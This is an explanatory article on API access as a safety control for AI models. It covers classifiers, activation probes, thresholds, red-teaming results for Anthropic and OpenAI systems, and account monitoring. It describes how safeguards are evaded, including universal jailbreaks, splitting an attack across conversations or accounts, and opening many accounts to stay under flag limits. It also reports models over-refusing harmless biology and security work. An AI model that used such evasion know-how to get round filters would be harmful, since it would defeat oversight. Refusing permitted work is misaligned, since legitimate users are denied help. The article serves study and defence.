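# API access to AI models as a safety control: blocking requests, tracking use, and what outsiders cannot see

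## What is API access to an AI model, and why do developers call it a safety measure?

An application programming interface (API) lets one piece of software send requests to another and receive answers. Companies that develop AI models use APIs to sell the use of a model without handing over the model itself. The model stays on the company's servers or a partner's, and a customer's program sends it text over the internet and gets text back. Apps such as ChatGPT work the same way, except that a person types the request. Both are forms of *hosted access*, which means using a model on servers the user does not control.

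The customer does not get the model's weights, which are the numbers, often billions of them, that make up most of a language model. Training adjusts these numbers gradually until the model predicts text well. The weights fit in a file, and anyone who has the file can run the model and train it further to behave in ways its developer did not intend. Some developers publish the file for anyone to download, and a model released this way is called an *open-weight model*.

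Developers who don't release their models' weights often give safety as a reason. A company that runs the model on its own machines can check each request, watch for abuse and cut off a customer. It can't do any of this once the weights are on someone else's computer.

### One request, from the customer's program to the answer

Suppose a small firm sells a chemistry study app that uses an AI model through an API. A student types a question about a reaction. The app sends the question to the firm's server, which forwards it to the provider (the company that runs the model) with an API key, a secret string of characters that serves as the firm's login. OpenAI's *API Overview*, a reference page for programmers, warns customers never to put the key in the app, where users could find it. The key ties the request to the firm's account, so the provider can count usage, limit the number of requests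 and send a bill. A cancelled key stops working within a few seconds. The key does not identify the student, though. OpenAI recommends that firms attach a stable code for each user, but does not require it.

Next, a *safety classifier* checks the student's question. This is an automated system that scores a request or answer for a forbidden kind of content. On Azure, the cloud service where Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models for business customers, the main classifiers cover hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, each on a four-step scale from "safe" to "high", according to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*. If the filter is set to block that category of content at that severity, the call fails and the firm's program receives an error code instead of an answer.

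A question that passes goes to the model, which produces its answer piece by piece. The model itself may also decline, because it was trained to refuse certain requests. To the student, this looks much the same as a filter's block. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, marks both as a "refusal" and adds a category that shows the firm which classifier, if any, caused the refusal.

Classifiers then score the answer too. On Azure, if the filter catches an answer that was due to arrive all at once, the answer normally comes back empty, with a mark giving the reason. An answer that streams to the screen as the model writes it stops partway. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that a firm using Claude can have another model take over a request that a classifier has declined. If Azure's filter is down or too slow, the request still goes through unfiltered, and the firm's program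 has to check for an error message to find out. This helps a firm that wants its app to keep working, but it is a problem for anyone who relies on the filter as a barrier.

Finally, API providers log and monitor use. OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may contain the question, the answer and the classifiers' results, for up to 30 days by default, with exceptions that include legal duties. Microsoft looks for patterns of abuse across a customer's requests and may have staff review requests its system flags. It also says that customers' prompts on Azure are not available to OpenAI. So one company can develop a model while another sees how people use it, and the company that runs the servers operates the day-to-day controls.

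The student sees an answer or a failure. The firm also sees a few details, such as an error code or the name of a category. Neither can inspect the machines that handle everything between the login and the reply.

### Six levels of release

An API is one of several ways to release a model. In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Irene Solaiman (2023) looked at systems made public between 2018 and 2022 and arranged the ways of releasing them into six levels, from closed to open. Solaiman works at Hugging Face, which hosts models for download.

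| Level | What people outside the developer get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or only an announcement | DeepMind's Gopher |
| Gradual or staged | The model in steps, with time between them to study the risks | OpenAI's GPT-2: four sizes over nine months |
| Hosted | A website or app for entering requests and reading results | Midjourney's image generator |
| Cloud-based or API | A channel for their own programs, sometimes with a way to train the model further at a distance | OpenAI's GPT-3, at first for requests only |
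| Downloadable | The weights, but not every other component, such as the training data | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | All components, with documentation | BLOOM, from the BigScience research community |

Solaiman distinguishes hosted access from API access because they let researchers do different things. A chat window allows little beyond typing and reading. Through an API, a researcher can send requests from a program and sometimes learn things the developer never published. For example, researchers worked out the sizes of the GPT-3 models through the API, using a testing tool from EleutherAI, an open research collective. The difference matters less for control, because in both cases the provider holds the weights and every request passes through its servers. "Hosted access" here therefore includes access through an API.

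A developer can also limit access to approved people at several of these levels. This works reasonably well for a hosted model, since the developer can withdraw its approval, but it is unreliable for a downloadable one, because an approved researcher can send the file to someone else. In 2022, Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted model and planned to publish the weights afterwards, but they leaked 12 days after the hosted release.

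### Lending the tool and keeping the information

The theory behind API access as a safety measure comes from Toby Shevlane's *Structured Access* (2022). Shevlane uses the term "structured access" for controlled, arm's-length use of a model, designed to prevent both harmful use and unauthorised copying or alteration. He thought publication was only part of the problem, whereas most of the debate about the misuse of AI research at the time was over which papers, code and weights developers should share.

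His argument starts from the fact that a model is both information and a tool. People can inspect, copy and pass on the file of weights, and on a suitable computer that file can finish an essay or sort social media posts by political leaning. A developer can let people use the tool while withholding the information they would need to rebuild it. Laboratories that print DNA to order already work this way. The customer receives the DNA, the machine stays in the laboratory, and staff can screen the order for anything that might go into a biological weapon.

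Shevlane argues that when a technology has many uses, developers cannot withhold only the dangerous information, because the same information serves good and bad purposes. Anyone who knows how to run a language model can run it for either, so a user has either too little information to do anything or enough to do everything. His example is DialoGPT, a chatbot from researchers at Microsoft. They worried about offensive output, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. The chatbot was unusable without that code, but users who found a substitute online had all of it. Developers also cannot take back information they have shared, even if the harm becomes clear only a year later, and people pass it on, including to those the developer would never have approved.

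Lending the tool, then, calls for two kinds of control:

- *Use controls* govern who may use the model, for what, and which capabilities they get. A developer that does not want its language model to diagnose illness could try to remove medical text from the training data. It could also vet its customers and turn away those who plan to use the model for diagnosis, which is a good deal simpler.
- *Modification and reproduction controls* stop users from altering the model or building their own version of it. A quota on requests is one example, because it hampers a customer who wants to collect a very large number of answers and train a rival model on them.

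Restrictions on how people use a model would not last long without controls that stop them from retraining or reproducing it. A user who could retrain the model would remove the restrictions, and one who could reproduce it would make a version without them.

None of this strictly requires an API. Shevlane describes methods for protecting models that run on the user's own machine, such as encrypting the weights or adding extra weights that wreck the model's performance if anyone changes them. Self-driving cars may need such methods because they cannot count on a good connection. But he calls protecting models this way an uphill struggle, and he treats hosting as the standard form of structured access.

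The argument for API access is most convincing about a provider's ability to change course. *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, a plain-language summary by Shevlane, connects this to the Collingridge dilemma, the idea that by the time people can see what a technology does to society, it is too late to reverse. A provider that discovers serious harm can restrict what its model does for customers or withdraw it entirely. Beyond that, the theory covers what hosting makes possible, but little about how well it works. It assumes that the provider can tell harmful requests from harmless ones and will act on what it finds even when the customer pays well. Shevlane had only a few early cases to draw on, mainly GPT-3, and said the approach was in its infancy. He also addressed the objection that API access concentrates power in developers' hands.

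### OpenAI's three reasons

GPT-3 set the pattern for this kind of release. In June 2020, OpenAI opened its API to a limited group of customers and gave three reasons for not publishing the models instead (OpenAI, 2020). First, sales would help pay for its research, safety and policy work. Second, the models were so large and expensive to run that few organisations apart from big companies could have used the weights, whereas smaller businesses could afford an API. Third, the models could be misused. OpenAI could not predict what people would do with them, so it thought it "inherently safer" to start with a few users and widen access over time than to publish something it could not adjust later.

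For the third reason, OpenAI reviewed each customer's application before it could go live, asking among other things how open-ended it was and who would use it. An application that let anyone generate large amounts of text on any subject was more suspect than one with a narrow purpose. OpenAI also said it would end access for uses such as harassment, spam and radicalisation. The company had taken a different approach with GPT-2 the year before, releasing increasingly large versions in stages and then publishing the full weights after seeing no significant misuse.

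API controls serve both safety and commercial purposes. A provider can use API keys to block spammers and to bill customers. Quotas make it harder to copy a model and strip out its restrictions, which also protects the provider's product from competitors. Anthropic's current list of reasons a classifier may decline a request includes one category for requests that could enable biological harm and another for help with developing competing AI models, which Anthropic restricts under its commercial terms. The customer gets the same kind of refusal in either case.

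Solaiman encountered the same ambiguity. Between 2018 and 2022, smaller language models tended towards the open end of her scale, and the most powerful ones, especially those from large companies, towards the closed end. This may be because more powerful models call for more caution, but the companies able to build them also have the most to sell.

The safety reason can be true even if the developer also has a commercial motive. But with that motive, the developer would quite possibly have chosen an API anyway, so the choice by itself is weak evidence that the developer takes misuse seriously and no evidence that its controls work.

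### What nobody can take back

OpenAI's third reason is based on comparing API access with downloadable weights, and the comparison is correct on the main point. A developer can delete the weights from its website, but it cannot delete the copies on other people's computers or see what those people do with them. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) observe in *Beyond Release*, a follow-up to the six levels, that a provider can monitor an API, limit the rate of requests and block a user at any time, while a model on a user's own hardware may not be monitored at all.

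OpenAI (2024) gave an example in a comment to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US government agency that was gathering views on open weights. OpenAI and Microsoft had detected and disrupted state-backed hacking groups that were using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. OpenAI argued that if the weights had been public, the groups could have run the models themselves without any contact with the company. That is hard to dispute, but OpenAI offered no evidence on whether losing their accounts slowed the hackers down.

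The hardware needed to run large models narrows the gap somewhat. Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from Meta, needs at least eight NVIDIA H100 chips even at reduced numerical precision, and Solaiman and colleagues estimated that the chips alone cost $200,000 or more in early 2025. But small models derived from DeepSeek-R1, a strong Chinese open-weight model, could already run on a personal computer.

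Several companies offer Llama, an open-weight model, through an API, and they can add their own filters and logs. But a user they refuse can download the weights and run the model without those filters or logs. An API therefore works as a safety measure only as long as the weights stay private.

Keeping the weights private has drawbacks for everyone outside the company. People who run a model themselves know which version they have, keep their data on their own systems and can study the model's inner workings. Solaiman and colleagues point out that people who use a model through an API may be dealing with filters they cannot see, which can give them a false idea of how well the model performs, and that the provider can change the model without telling them. The case for API access therefore depends on how much control the provider gains and how much outsiders can no longer see.

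## How does a provider block sensitive requests, and how often does it err?

Providers prevent harmful answers mainly by training models to refuse requests and by using classifiers. Some also add a small detector that monitors the model's internal activity while it writes. All of these methods let some harmful requests through and block some harmless ones. How often each error occurs depends on the quality of the classifiers and on how many legitimate customers the provider is willing to refuse.

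### The layers, from training to probes

As a first layer of protection, developers train the model on examples of requests it should decline, and it learns to decline similar ones. This costs nothing extra once the model is running, but users keep finding prompts, called *jailbreaks*, that get around it. Anthropic worries most about *universal jailbreaks*, which work on nearly every forbidden question in a field, because someone who has one can use the model as if it had no safeguards.

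Providers therefore place classifiers around the model. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) explains how Anthropic builds them. The company first writes a "constitution", a list of rules in plain English about what to allow and what to block. For chemical weapons, the rules allow explaining high-school chemistry and listing common medications, but block help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals. A language model with no safety training then writes questions and answers to match the rules, software translates and rewords them for variety, and the team trains the classifiers on the result. If a new danger appears, the company can change the rules, generate new examples and retrain. The rules need to list allowed subjects because classifiers trained only on what to block reject too many harmless requests.

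An *input classifier* checks the question before the model answers. An *output classifier* checks the answer as the model writes it, one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, and estimates after each token whether the whole answer will turn out to be harmful. If the estimate gets too high, the answer stops. The provider can't wait for the complete answer because customers expect text to appear at once, and it can't take back text they have already seen. During Anthropic's tests, a fault in the surrounding software sent participants up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer.

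The last layer sits inside the model. A language model passes long lists of numbers from one stage of its computation to the next, and these numbers, called activations, carry traces of what the text is about. A *probe* multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability that the exchange is harmful:

p = σ(w · a + b)

Here *a* is the list of activations, *w* is the list of weights, *b* is a constant, and σ is a function that converts any number to one between 0 and 1. Engineers find the weights by training the probe on labelled exchanges. The probe adds almost no computation because the model computes the activations anyway. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a probe on one mid-sized open-weight model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for even a small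 separate classifier.

Training a probe to work on unfinished answers takes care because the labels describe whole exchanges, and a harmful exchange can begin exactly like a harmless one. If the training penalised low scores on the opening of a harmful exchange, the probe would learn to give high scores to harmless openings too. Anthropic's method puts most of the weight on passages where the probe's score is highest. It also averages the score over 16 tokens, so that a single alarming word doesn't end an answer.

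Only whoever runs a model can read its activations, so a customer using it through an API can filter the text going in and coming out but cannot add a probe.

Sharma and colleagues measured what the earlier layers contribute by replaying a random sample of prompts that testers had written to attack the system. A model with no safety training gave harmful answers to about 16% of them. Trained refusals lowered this only to about 14%, so in this test they clearly did little to stop people who were trying to get around them. Adding an input classifier lowered the rate to 2%, and using both input and output classifiers lowered it to 0.5%. The starting figure is low because the testers had changed many of the questions to get past the filters, so it doesn't indicate what a skilled attacker could get from an unguarded model.

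### Thresholds, and why harmless requests dominate the alarms

A classifier scores each request, and the provider chooses the *threshold*, the score at which the system blocks. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful requests but also flags more harmless ones. Unless the classifier separates the two groups perfectly, no threshold eliminates both kinds of error.

In 2025, Anthropic first limited how many wrong refusals its classifiers could cause. On longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of people's exchanges with chatbots, the classifiers could add at most half a percentage point to the model's refusal rate without them. Anthropic then picked the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks within that limit and two looser ones on other data.

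Even half a percentage point adds up to a lot of errors, because harmful requests are rare and the number of harmless ones is very large. In an invented example, a provider receives 10 million requests, of which 100 are harmful. Its classifier catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. A second check, applied only to the flagged requests, keeps 95% of the true alarms and 1% of the false ones.

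| | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| All traffic | 100 | 9,999,900 |
| Flagged by the first check | 95 | about 10,000 |
| Flagged by both checks | about 90 | about 100 |

Fewer than one in a hundred of the first classifier's alarms is correct, even though most people would call the classifier excellent. If the provider acted on every alarm, it would refuse about 10,000 customers' requests to stop 95 harmful ones. After the second check, nearly half the alarms are correct, but about ten harmful requests get through, instead of the five with the first check alone.

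The arithmetic assumes that one request in 100,000 is harmful, but a real provider doesn't know the true proportion. It also assumes that every harmful request has the same 95% chance of detection, whereas attackers look for the kinds that the classifier misses and try again after a refusal. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting through, someone who made 20 attempts would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. Finally, the arithmetic assumes that the second check clears 99% of the false alarms it receives. The first classifier has already got those requests wrong, and a second one trained on the same examples may well make the same mistakes. In that case, far more than 100 false alarms would remain.

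Cunningham and colleagues found some evidence that a probe helps with this last problem. On a set of attempted jailbreaks, the scores of a probe and a separate classifier agreed less closely than the scores of two separate classifiers. The probe and the classifier had less overlap in their errors, and together they caught more attempts than either did alone.

Providers run the check that needs less compute first, partly because a false alarm at that stage does little harm. It sends the request to a second check, and the customer probably notices nothing. The provider can therefore set a low threshold at the first stage and use a weaker classifier there. In one of Anthropic's two-stage systems, a small classifier read every exchange and passed about 10% of them to a second classifier that used roughly three times as much compute per exchange. For every 100 exchanges, the first stage used 100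 units of compute and the second about 30. The first classifier accounted for 77% of the total because it read everything, so Anthropic later replaced it with a probe.

### Thousands of hours of paid attacks

Anthropic has tested its classifiers mostly through *red teaming*, in which people attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. For the first version, it invited 405 people, of whom about 183 actively participated, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Participants had to get the model to answer ten questions related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic estimated that they spent between 3,200 and 7,400 hours trying.

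Participants submitted 113 reports, none of which answered all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model. The most successful participant answered six questions in about the same detail as the unguarded model, across all of their reports combined.

All ten are required because a weapon takes many steps to make, and a non-expert who gets stuck on one may not finish. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model in which an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. With ten steps, the chance of getting a detailed answer to every one would be about 0.6%. The model assumes that the steps are independent and equally hard, which real steps are not.

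However, the prototype that withstood all those hours of testing refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. A provider could not sell a model that refused nearly half its users' requests, so the test shows that strong classifiers are possible, but not whether a classifier can be both strong and usable.

Anthropic then built a usable version that covered only chemical weapons. In an automated test, it refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model's trained refusals alone. The test included kinds of attack that were not in the classifiers' training data, but the paid attackers never tried to break this version. On 5,000 real conversations, it added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate, or about 19 conversations, and it increased the cost of running the model by 23.7%. The extra refusals disproportionately affected chemistry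 questions. When the team applied the improved method to all four kinds of weapon, the false-positive rate on real traffic was higher, at about 1.74%.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* describes Anthropic's attempt to make the system stronger while using less compute. Anthropic first changed the system to judge each question and answer together, since some answers look harmless on their own. It then added the two-stage arrangement and finally the probe. In the finished system, the probe checks every exchange and passes about 5.5% to a larger classifier, and the final score gives their two scores roughly equal weight.

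The team counted a "high-risk" weakness whenever a single attack got detailed enough answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. Cunningham and colleagues report these results for the four designs:

| Design | High-risk weaknesses found | Attack attempts | Computing cost (first design = 100) | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
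| One classifier for question and answer together | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours trying to break the final design, and none found a jailbreak that made the model answer all eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. The final design uses about a fortieth of the computing power of the second design, which is the best-supported result in the table.

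The evidence on robustness is weaker than it looks. The final design has the lowest rate of weaknesses per attempt, but that rate is based on one discovery. A second would have doubled the rate, making it slightly higher than the rates for both designs above it. Nobody in the paid programme found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage system in the third row, but expert attackers outside the programme did, with a lot of effort and automated tools. An unsuccessful search sets a rough lower limit on the effort an attacker needs, but it can't show that no jailbreak exists.

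Cunningham and colleagues compare their refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% of a year earlier, but most of that fall must come from something other than the new arrangement of classifiers, such as different thresholds. When they rebuilt the earlier design for their own tests, it refused only 0.073% of real traffic, and the final design refuses slightly more than the two before it. A rate of 0.05% is still 5,000 refusals in 10 million requests. That count includes correct refusals, but if harmful requests are anywhere near as rare as in the invented example, nearly all of the refusals are mistakes.

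### OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI faced a harder version of the problem with GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. It is the first model the company has rated "Critical" for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes an arrangement of filters similar to Anthropic's. A fast classifier first checks whether a conversation concerns cybersecurity or biological and chemical risks. If it does, a slower model identifies the kind of content and blocks the most dangerous kinds. For higher-risk uses, OpenAI also has classifiers that read Astra's activations. If one of these raises an alarm, the output pauses for a separate check and resumes if the check finds no problem, so a false alarm at this stage causes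 a short delay.

Before the release, *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reported that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. OpenAI ran the test with the production filters switched off, so the figure covers only trained refusals, and the complete system should stop more. The comparison with the earlier model is somewhat unfair, because other AI models had generated the attacks specifically to get past earlier GPT models. OpenAI itself says the older models' low scores were to be expected. Half the attacks came from a model that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training, which makes it less likely that Astra had simply learned to recognise patterns in that model's attacks.

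For the model and filters together, the card mostly reports what attackers failed to do:

- Cyber jailbreaks that had worked on earlier systems produced no working exploits on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into attacks.
- OpenAI's own search for new methods did find jailbreaks that got help with developing exploits. The company says it has put countermeasures in place and is still testing them.
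- Four private red-teaming organisations found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, even though they could see which stage of the filters had blocked them. To count, a jailbreak had to unlock forbidden work without making the model much worse at it.

These results are useful, but none of them shows what share of harmful requests the finished system misses. OpenAI says that universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this type, and that it aims to make finding one slow and expensive.

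The effect on legitimate users is easier to see. Security teams often write a "proof of concept", a small working attack that shows whether a flaw in their software is dangerous. Astra completed 2.4% of such tasks with the standard safeguards and 92% with the looser safeguards that OpenAI gives to vetted defenders. The filters and trained refusals therefore stop nearly all of this work for everyone else. OpenAI warned before the release that the safeguards might also interrupt work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity, especially during long tasks.

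SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risks, tested Astra for both kinds of error by sending it biology requests that it thought the system should refuse and others that it thought harmless. Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio wanted refused, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It let through the remaining one in six or so, though its answers to them were not necessarily dangerous. Astra answered 95.3% of the harmless requests, down from 99% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which means it blocked nearly one in twenty.

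This doesn't fit very well with OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which claims that Astra handles unsafe requests better and avoids more unnecessary refusals. That may be true on average across subjects, but in biology OpenAI's own test of trained refusals also shows Astra answering slightly fewer harmless questions than its predecessor (97.8% compared with 98.9%), so there, at least, the company accepted more refusals in exchange for better protection.

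### Claude Fable 5 and the blocked biologists

Anthropic made a much more drastic trade when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026), a guide for programmers, lists the three subjects that the classifiers blocked at launch: offensive cybersecurity, biology and the life sciences, and attempts to extract the model's summarised reasoning. The biology category included laboratory methods and molecular mechanisms, which are a large part of what biologists ask about.

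Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* gives the current, longer list. It places the extraction of reasoning under distillation (training one model on another's answers) and adds a narrow set of tasks in the development of advanced language models. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic at first limited these development tasks without telling users, and that when it made the limits visible, it warned of more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

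Anthropic uses the term *fallback* when another model answers a blocked request. Fable 5 falls back to a less capable model, which at launch was Claude Opus 4.8. By September 2026, Opus 5 answered blocked biology questions, while Opus 4.8 still answered the cybersecurity ones. Fallback makes a low threshold for blocking easier to defend, because a customer whose request the classifier wrongly flags gets a weaker answer instead of none.

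Anthropic's apps automatically switch the conversation to the Opus model, show a notice, and stay on Opus until the user switches back. The classifiers check all of Fable 5's input, including files and search results, so a user can lose access to Fable 5 because of a passage in a document someone else wrote.

A firm using the API has to ask for fallback in every request. If it doesn't, a blocked request returns status code 200, which normally means success. The "refusal" mark is in a separate field, so a program that checks only for error codes will treat the block as an ordinary answer. The category can also be missing.

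Programmers can miss a fallback. If a classifier blocks a streamed answer before the first word, the stream begins with the Opus model's text, and nothing in it marks the change. Later turns in the same conversation may also go straight to Opus without a marker. The finished response names the model that answered and records each attempt, but a firm that logs only the model it requested will log the wrong one for these answers.

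Customers may also have to pay for blocked requests. At launch, Anthropic did not charge for a request that a classifier blocked before any answer appeared. By September 2026, it did charge if the block came from the classifier for biology, distillation or AI development. It says that charging disrupts coordinated attacks on the safeguards, and that it chose these categories because they have the lowest false-positive rates. Charging makes repeated attempts more expensive for attackers, but a biologist whose harmless question is blocked also pays.

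Complaints began almost immediately. Claburn (2026) reported in The Register, a technology news site, that the model was refusing customers' harmless questions (*It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*). According to Silicon Canals, another technology news site, when Fable 5 was asked what a prion is (a misfolded protein that causes brain disease), it handed the question to a weaker model. Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder who had recently joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

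Anthropic had said in advance that the safeguards would catch some harmless requests, and that they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. But how often users were blocked depended heavily on their work. A lawyer might use Fable 5 for weeks without being blocked, while a biologist could expect blocks throughout the day.

Anthropic says in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) that it deliberately launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked. Its tests suggested that Fable 5 could give someone trying to make a biological weapon help that they could not find anywhere else. A classifier precise enough to separate such requests from ordinary biology would have taken weeks or months longer to develop, so Anthropic released the model with a crude one rather than delay it for everybody. The classifier also had a safety margin, so it blocked questions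 that were very probably harmless but similar to those it was meant to block.

This decision was reasonable if the danger was as great as Anthropic believed, because a wrongly blocked student could still get an answer from Opus, while nobody could undo a biological attack. But the company was also choosing to sell its model sooner, and biologists bore most of the burden.

For the August update, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in more detail, asked internal and outside experts for comments, and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's own testing, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. Questions about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology should now mostly reach Fable 5. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus, and Anthropic advises against using Fable 5 for professional biology research or drug development.

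If the new classifier catches dangerous requests as well as the old one did, the 85% fall means that roughly six in seven biology fallbacks at launch were unnecessary by Anthropic's current standard. The announcement says that the retrained classifier still "generally" triggers on harmful and dual-use research, but it gives no figure for the share of harmful requests missed before or after the change. A provider can count blocks in real traffic, but it has to estimate misses by testing the classifier on requests already known to be harmful, because the system doesn't distinguish a harmful request that gets through from a harmless one. Without those estimates, readers can't tell whether the fall in fallbacks came from a more precise classifier, a more permissive one, or some of each.

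The same trade-off recurs with each more capable model. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, Opus 5 answers biology questions without falling back to another model because it is less capable than Fable 5 at long research tasks. Opus 5's successor, Opus 5.5, is better at biology, so Anthropic gave it classifiers similar to Fable 5's, and it passes dual-use questions back to Opus 5. A customer who upgrades can find that the new model won't answer questions the old one did.

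### The same question from a defender and an attacker

Some of these errors would remain even if a filter understood text perfectly. Shevlane observes that the same information serves good and bad purposes, and this is also true of requests. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against. The blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A security team writes the same working attack a criminal would, but does so to find out whether a flaw needs urgent repair.

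Suppose 1,000 people send a provider exactly the same question, and 999 of them are defenders and one is an attacker. A classifier given only the question scores all 1,000 the same, so the provider can either answer the attacker along with the defenders or refuse them all. More training data won't help, since nothing in the text distinguishes the attacker from the defenders. Asking people for their reasons doesn't help much either, because the attacker can give the same reasons as everyone else.

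Anthropic counts a flag as a false positive only if the content lies outside what it intends to block, and it intends to block dual-use virology. When Fable 5 passes a vaccine researcher's question to Opus 5, the researcher gets a worse answer, but the flag doesn't count as a false positive because the classifier worked as intended. A provider could therefore publish a false-positive rate near zero even if its service were useless to an entire profession.

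Missing context can also hide harm. OpenAI's description of the threats to Astra includes users who build an attack from individually permissible steps, spread across several conversations or accounts. A filter that examines one exchange at a time has no grounds to block any of these steps. Anthropic now judges the question and answer together, which adds a little context, and OpenAI's monitoring uses more context for users the company considers high-risk. But to tell a defender from an attacker, the provider usually needs facts that are not in the request, such as who the customer is and what else the account has been used for.

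## How does a provider track use, and what does it do with what it finds?

A provider needs stored records to see what else an account has been used for. Automated systems search these records for signs of abuse, and staff look at the cases that seem serious. The provider may then restrict the account, ban it or tell the police. This tracking has exposed spam networks and state-backed hackers that the filters missed, but often after they had done damage. It also requires the provider to hold data that many customers don't want it to have.

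### What the records contain and who can read them

Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* sets the same 30-day limit as OpenAI for storing API customers' requests and answers. If Anthropic's classifiers flag text as a violation of its usage policy, the company may keep the text for up to two years and the classifiers' scores for up to seven, so the score from a mistaken flag may remain after the text that would show the mistake has been deleted.

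Both companies keep data longer when the law requires it, so a court order to preserve evidence overrides their deletion schedules. In its response to The New York Times's demands for user data, OpenAI says of several products that it removes conversations within 30 days "unless we are legally required to retain them".

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that staff cannot, by default, read stored conversations with the company's most capable models. A small group of approved reviewers can open a conversation if, for example, an automated system has flagged it, and each access goes into a log that reviewers cannot alter. Eligible organisations can get records of who opened their data, which lets them check whether Anthropic follows these limits.

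### Why three flags mean more than one

A single flag says little about a customer, because ordinary people set off classifiers too. Several flags on the same account say much more. Suppose a classifier flags 2% of an ordinary user's requests and 20% of an abuser's, and each sends 20 requests. If the flags are independent of each other, the chance of exactly *k* flags is

P(k) = C(20, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)²⁰⁻ᵏ

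where *p* is the chance of a flag on one request and C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* requests out of 20. Adding up the chances gives:

| Flags in 20 requests | Ordinary user | Abuser |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | 33% | 99% |
| At least two | 6% | 93% |
| At least three | 0.7% | 79% |

A provider that investigated every account after one flag would investigate a third of its ordinary customers. Waiting for three flags would reduce that share to less than 1% and still find about four in five abusers.

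However, abusers are rare, which causes the same problem here as it does for filters. Among a million accounts that include 100 abusers, the three-flag rule would pick out about 79 abusers and 7,100 ordinary users. About one in 90 of those accounts would belong to an abuser. Staff can use the rule to decide which accounts to review, but a provider that used it to ban people automatically would mostly ban ordinary users.

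The assumption of independence also makes the result look better than it is. A nurse who asks about overdoses, or a tester who looks for security flaws, will repeatedly set off the same classifier for the same innocent reason. If 1% of the ordinary users did work that triggered flags at the abuser's rate, they would add about 7,900 false alarms and more than double the total. An abuser can also avoid the rule by opening ten accounts and sending two requests from each, since no account can then reach three flags. To catch this, the provider has to link the accounts.

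### From a flag to a ban

After an automated system flags a conversation, a person usually decides whether the customer broke the rules. The reviewer can see the surrounding conversation, which may show that the flagged sentence came from a novel or a security course. If the customer did break the rules, the company can respond without banning them. It can send a warning, which makes most sense when the customer is a firm and one of its users caused the flag. OpenAI also makes Astra refuse a wider range of cybersecurity requests from accounts it considers higher-risk, but those customers can still use the model for other things.

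Bans tend to follow serious or organised abuse. Anthropic, for example, forbids sexually explicit content but generally doesn't close an account for a single violation. After a ban, the company may also notify the victims of a hacking attack, share details with other AI companies or go to the police. US law requires AI providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material, but for most other kinds of abuse the company largely decides for itself when to report.

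### Clio, a way to find abuse nobody thought to look for

Classifiers find only the kinds of abuse that their designers had in mind. Anthropic built a system called Clio to show staff what people use its models for, including uses that nobody expected, without anyone having to read the conversations. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe five steps:

1. A language model answers a set question about each conversation, such as what the user wanted done, and leaves out private details.
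2. Software turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups the conversations whose numbers are close together.
3. A model reads a sample from each group and writes a title and a short description, again without private details.
4. The system sorts the groups into broader categories, because a large collection of conversations can produce thousands of them.
5. Staff explore the groups on a map, which they can colour by size, language or how often the safety classifiers flagged the conversations.

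To protect privacy, Clio discards groups that contain too few conversations or accounts. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from summaries like these, gives 50 conversations as an example minimum. Another model then reads the remaining descriptions and removes any that reveal private information. When Anthropic audited a run on 5,000 conversations, it found no private information in the final groups, but the system has no mathematical guarantee of privacy. Such a guarantee is hard to give for descriptions in ordinary language.

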